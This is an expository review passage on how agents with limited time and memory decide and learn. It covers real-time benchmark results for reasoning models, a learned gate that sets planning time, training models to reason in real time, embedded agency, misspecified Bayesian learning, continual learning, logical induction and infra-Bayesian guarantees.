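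To separate slow thinking from poor thinking, Tang and colleagues tested six of the models on two other clocks as well. One stopped while the model was thinking. The other advanced by one second for every 64 tokens, so that a model gained nothing from running on fast hardware. They tried each model at low and high reasoning effort. These are some of the results:

| Model | Clock | Success, low effort | Success, high effort |
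|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Stopped during thought | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Advanced with tokens | 44% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | Advanced with tokens | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stopped during thought | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Real | 6% | 8% |

On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 did better with more thinking when the clock stopped but worse when the clock kept running. The thinking itself was no worse, so the model probably acted too late. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, while Kimi-K3 gained from thinking longer even as time passed. A single task accounts for two percentage points, so chance could explain much of any one difference. The results across all six models are firmer evidence, since high effort helped all of them when the clock stopped but had mixed effects when it ran.

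In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline, then kept rechecking the coordinates of its move for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time. An AI judge classified 2,326 failed attempts on the real clock and attributed 19% to poorly timed deliberation of this kind. Another 13% came from acting when the model should have waited, or the reverse. Speed alone doesn't solve the problem, because three models with a fixed, low amount of thought almost never deliberated too long, but this second kind of mistake still made up 26% of their failures.

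### Learning how long to think

Ideally, an agent should think longer when more thought is likely to change its decision and waiting will do little harm. It should weigh the same two things when deciding whether to make another observation. But deciding how long to think also takes time.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, get round this by making that decision very fast. Their agent has a planner that searches through possible future moves and chooses better ones the longer it searches. A small neural network, which they call a gate, uses the current situation to set how many frames of the game the planner may use. The gate learned by trial and error, and each of its decisions takes a tiny fraction of the time the search does. While the planner searches, a quick policy keeps the agent moving. The planner takes those moves into account, so its plan is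 for the situation the agent will be in when it carries the plan out.

The tests of the gate used three real-time games and two board games in which thinking uses up a player's clock. In the real-time games, the planner averaged 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chose, so any advantage from the gate did not come from extra computing. The table compares the gate with the best rule that always plans for a fixed length of time. For Speed Hex and Speed Go, the table gives the expected score per game.

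| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In Snake, the best fixed planning time was a single frame per move, the shortest available. The gate still did better by occasionally planning for longer, especially when the snake had little room. In Pac-Man, the gate reacted at once if a ghost was close and planned further ahead if the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it acted quickly on a nearly empty board and took longer on a crowded one.

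The gate also worked without retraining when the game and the planner ran on separate processors, with scores close to those in the simulation. But Muppidi and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator of each game. An agent that is still learning how the world works would sometimes plan for a situation that does not occur.

A language model can learn to adjust its thinking without a separate gate. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. They showed it each new game state as it reasoned, so that it could revise its reasoning. They also gave it plenty of time per step at first and gradually reduced that time during training.

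They then tested it with between 400 and 50 tokens per step. A model trained in games that waited for its moves lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest time pressure, while theirs lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on. In Snake with 50 tokens per step, the first model scored 0.02. Training in real time raised the score to 0.55, showing the model new states as it reasoned raised it to 0.60, and gradually reducing the time raised it to 0.85. The final version scored 0.60 on a task left out of training.

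Schneider and colleagues found that even at 50 tokens per step, the models trained to reason under time limits did at least as well as one trained to act without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning may still be useful when time is short. The mistake that hurt performance in these games was reasoning for as long as one would if the game paused between actions.

### A world that contains the agent

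More time would not help an agent whose memory is too small for the world it has to predict. Demski and Garrabrant contrast an agent that is part of its environment with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can, in principle, hold every possible version of it in mind. To model everything in its world in detail, the agent would have to model itself in detail, and that model of itself would be as large as the whole agent.

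They also describe an obstacle that more memory wouldn't remove. If the ferry captain reads the agent's forecast and then does the opposite, no forecast that the captain sees can be right.

An agent in this position can still update the probabilities of its hypotheses, even though none of them is true. If the days are independent and one hypothesis is closer to the truth than all the others, the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis, like the mistaken Bayesian in the betting market. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Change detection uses the same measure.

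An agent might consider only two hypotheses, that the ferry is late on 60% of days and that it is late on 30%, when the true figure is 45%. Both are off by 15 percentage points, but 60% has the smaller divergence from the truth (0.0457, against 0.0498 for 30%), so the agent will eventually become certain of 60%. After 385 days, there is only a 57% chance that the agent favours 60%, but about an 80% chance that it is more than 95% sure of one hypothesis or the other. The chance that it favours 60% doesn't reach 95% until about 170 years have passed.

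If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent never settles on one. Suppose the ferry is late on half of days and the agent considers only 40% and 60%. As in Wald's test, the odds depend only on the difference between the number of late days and the number of on-time days. After 385 days, that difference is typically about 20, which makes the odds more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. Yet the agent is certain to favor the other eventually, and it will keep switching forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that without a true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities may not match the observed frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causes wrong.

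One useful guarantee still holds. A forecast's logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent gives a hypothesis prior probability w, the agent's total loss up to any date exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most ln(1/w). The bound holds because the probability the agent gives to the whole record is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it is at least w times the probability that the one hypothesis gives.

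The limit is ln 2, or 0.69, for two equally likely hypotheses and only 13.8 for a million, however long the agent continues and whatever the ferry does. But the guarantee is relative to the agent's own hypotheses, which may all be poor. If the true chance is 45%, a forecaster who always says 60% can expect to lose 17.6 more in total over 385 days than one who knows the truth.

The guarantee also covers only predictions, not actions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every world that a computer program could produce. Its predictions have bounded loss compared with those of any computable method, even if the true world isn't one it considers. The known results about its actions all assume that it is. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers.

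### When a fixed world seems to change

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a small agent may have to keep learning forever even if the world never changes. In their simplest example, restated here for the ferry, each day's result has a fixed chance p of being the opposite of the previous day's. Suppose p is either 0.1 or 0.6, and the agent thinks these equally likely. If it had room for the whole record, it could count the reversals and would usually know within two weeks which value is right.

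Suppose the agent has room for only one bit of information. It can remember whether the ferry was late yesterday, but it can't also keep a count. In Kumar and colleagues' solution, it stores yesterday's result and relies on its prior average for p, the chance that the ferry's result differs from the previous day's. That average is 0.35, which is below one half, so the agent always predicts that the ferry will do the same as yesterday. If p is 0.6, it is right on 40% of days, while an agent that knew p would be right on 60%. This difference never shrinks, so after 385 days the agent has made about 77 more mistakes on average. The contents of its memory change from day to day, although p stays the same.

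The other example is an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in each of two seasons. A large agent learns both patterns and can then stop learning. An agent with a small neural network has room for only one, so it has to relearn each pattern when its season returns. From its behaviour alone, the small agent would seem to be tracking a changing world.

Forgetting can be the right policy for such an agent. Suppose the year has two seasons of equal length, the ferry is late on 20% of days in one and 60% in the other, and the agent has room for only one running estimate. If it never forgets, its estimate settles near 40%, and its regret under squared loss is 0.04 a day, or about 7.3 per season. If it starts afresh whenever the timetable changes, its regret is only about 1.3 per season. An agent with room for two estimates would do better, because it could keep one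 for each season and return to it the next year.

To the agent, real drift looks much like the apparent change caused by limited memory, and a short window can help with both. More memory would remove the apparent change, but no amount would remove real drift. Kumar and colleagues also object to judging a learning system by how much it remembers of old tasks. Forgetting a fact that will never matter again does no harm, and forgetting a useful one may do little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly.

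They propose to judge agents by their average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computing. This standard has a familiar weakness, which they acknowledge. An agent that acted badly for its first 10,000 steps (27 years, at one step a day) and then behaved well would get the same average as one that behaved well from the start. They suspect that the problem matters less for a limited agent in a complex world, because it must keep relearning and slow relearning lowers its average, although the first 27 years would still have no effect on the average.

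### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might have enough memory to store the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, yet lack the time to work out most of what follows from them. It would then be uncertain about the consequences of its own beliefs, much as a person is uncertain what a ten-hour computer program will print until it finishes.

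Bayesian updating works badly when predictions take time to compute. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough mathematical theory. An agent that updates on one proved fact after another therefore has no fully correct hypothesis to find, and its beliefs can swing wildly. Logical induction, which Garrabrant developed with colleagues, replaces full consistency with a weaker requirement. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices. Each day, for each of many statements, the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The requirement is that no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

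Prices that meet this standard settle down in the long run. They also come to reflect any pattern that a fast method could exploit, often well before anyone could finish the full calculation. But the standard only rules out unlimited profit, so prices can meet it even if a trader makes a million dollars and then stops. An agent could set every price to 42 cents for the first ten billion days and still meet the standard. Logical induction therefore guarantees nothing by a given date, just like the estimator that returned 42. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

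Infra-Bayesian learning, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, deals with agents that act. Ordinary guarantees of low regret can fail completely in a world the agent hasn't considered. Suppose a commuter considers only worlds in which the ferry has the same chance of being late every day. The commuter takes the worse of two routes as long as the ferry's record has alternated perfectly between late and punctual, and the better route once the pattern breaks. In every world the commuter considers, the pattern breaks so soon that the commuter takes the worse route on only about two days on average. If the ferry does alternate, the commuter takes the worse route forever. A guarantee that covers only the worlds considered doesn't exclude this rule, though nobody would choose it on purpose.

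An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a commuter might consider the hypothesis that the ferry is worth 1 every Monday and anything from 0 to 1 on other days, while the bus is worth at least 0.5 every day. The agent judges each plan by the worst result the hypothesis allows. The commuter's best plan is therefore to take the ferry on Mondays and the bus on other days, which is worth at least (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or about 0.57 a day. If such a hypothesis is true, the agent's average is guaranteed to eventually be at least about this good, even if the agent has no accurate model of what the ferry does from Tuesday to Sunday.

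Such a guarantee can be weak when conditions are better than the worst case. If the bus turns out to be worth 0.7 a day, a commuter who always takes it gets more than 0.57. The commuter can then ignore the Monday ferry forever and still meet the guarantee, even though using the ferry would raise the average to 0.74.

The general theorem also describes a limit, in which the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future, and it doesn't bound how long learning takes. Some results for repeated choices give bounds that hold after a stated number of rounds. But the theory requires that the agent can learn which hypotheses are true without doing itself lasting harm, so it gives no guarantee in a world with traps.
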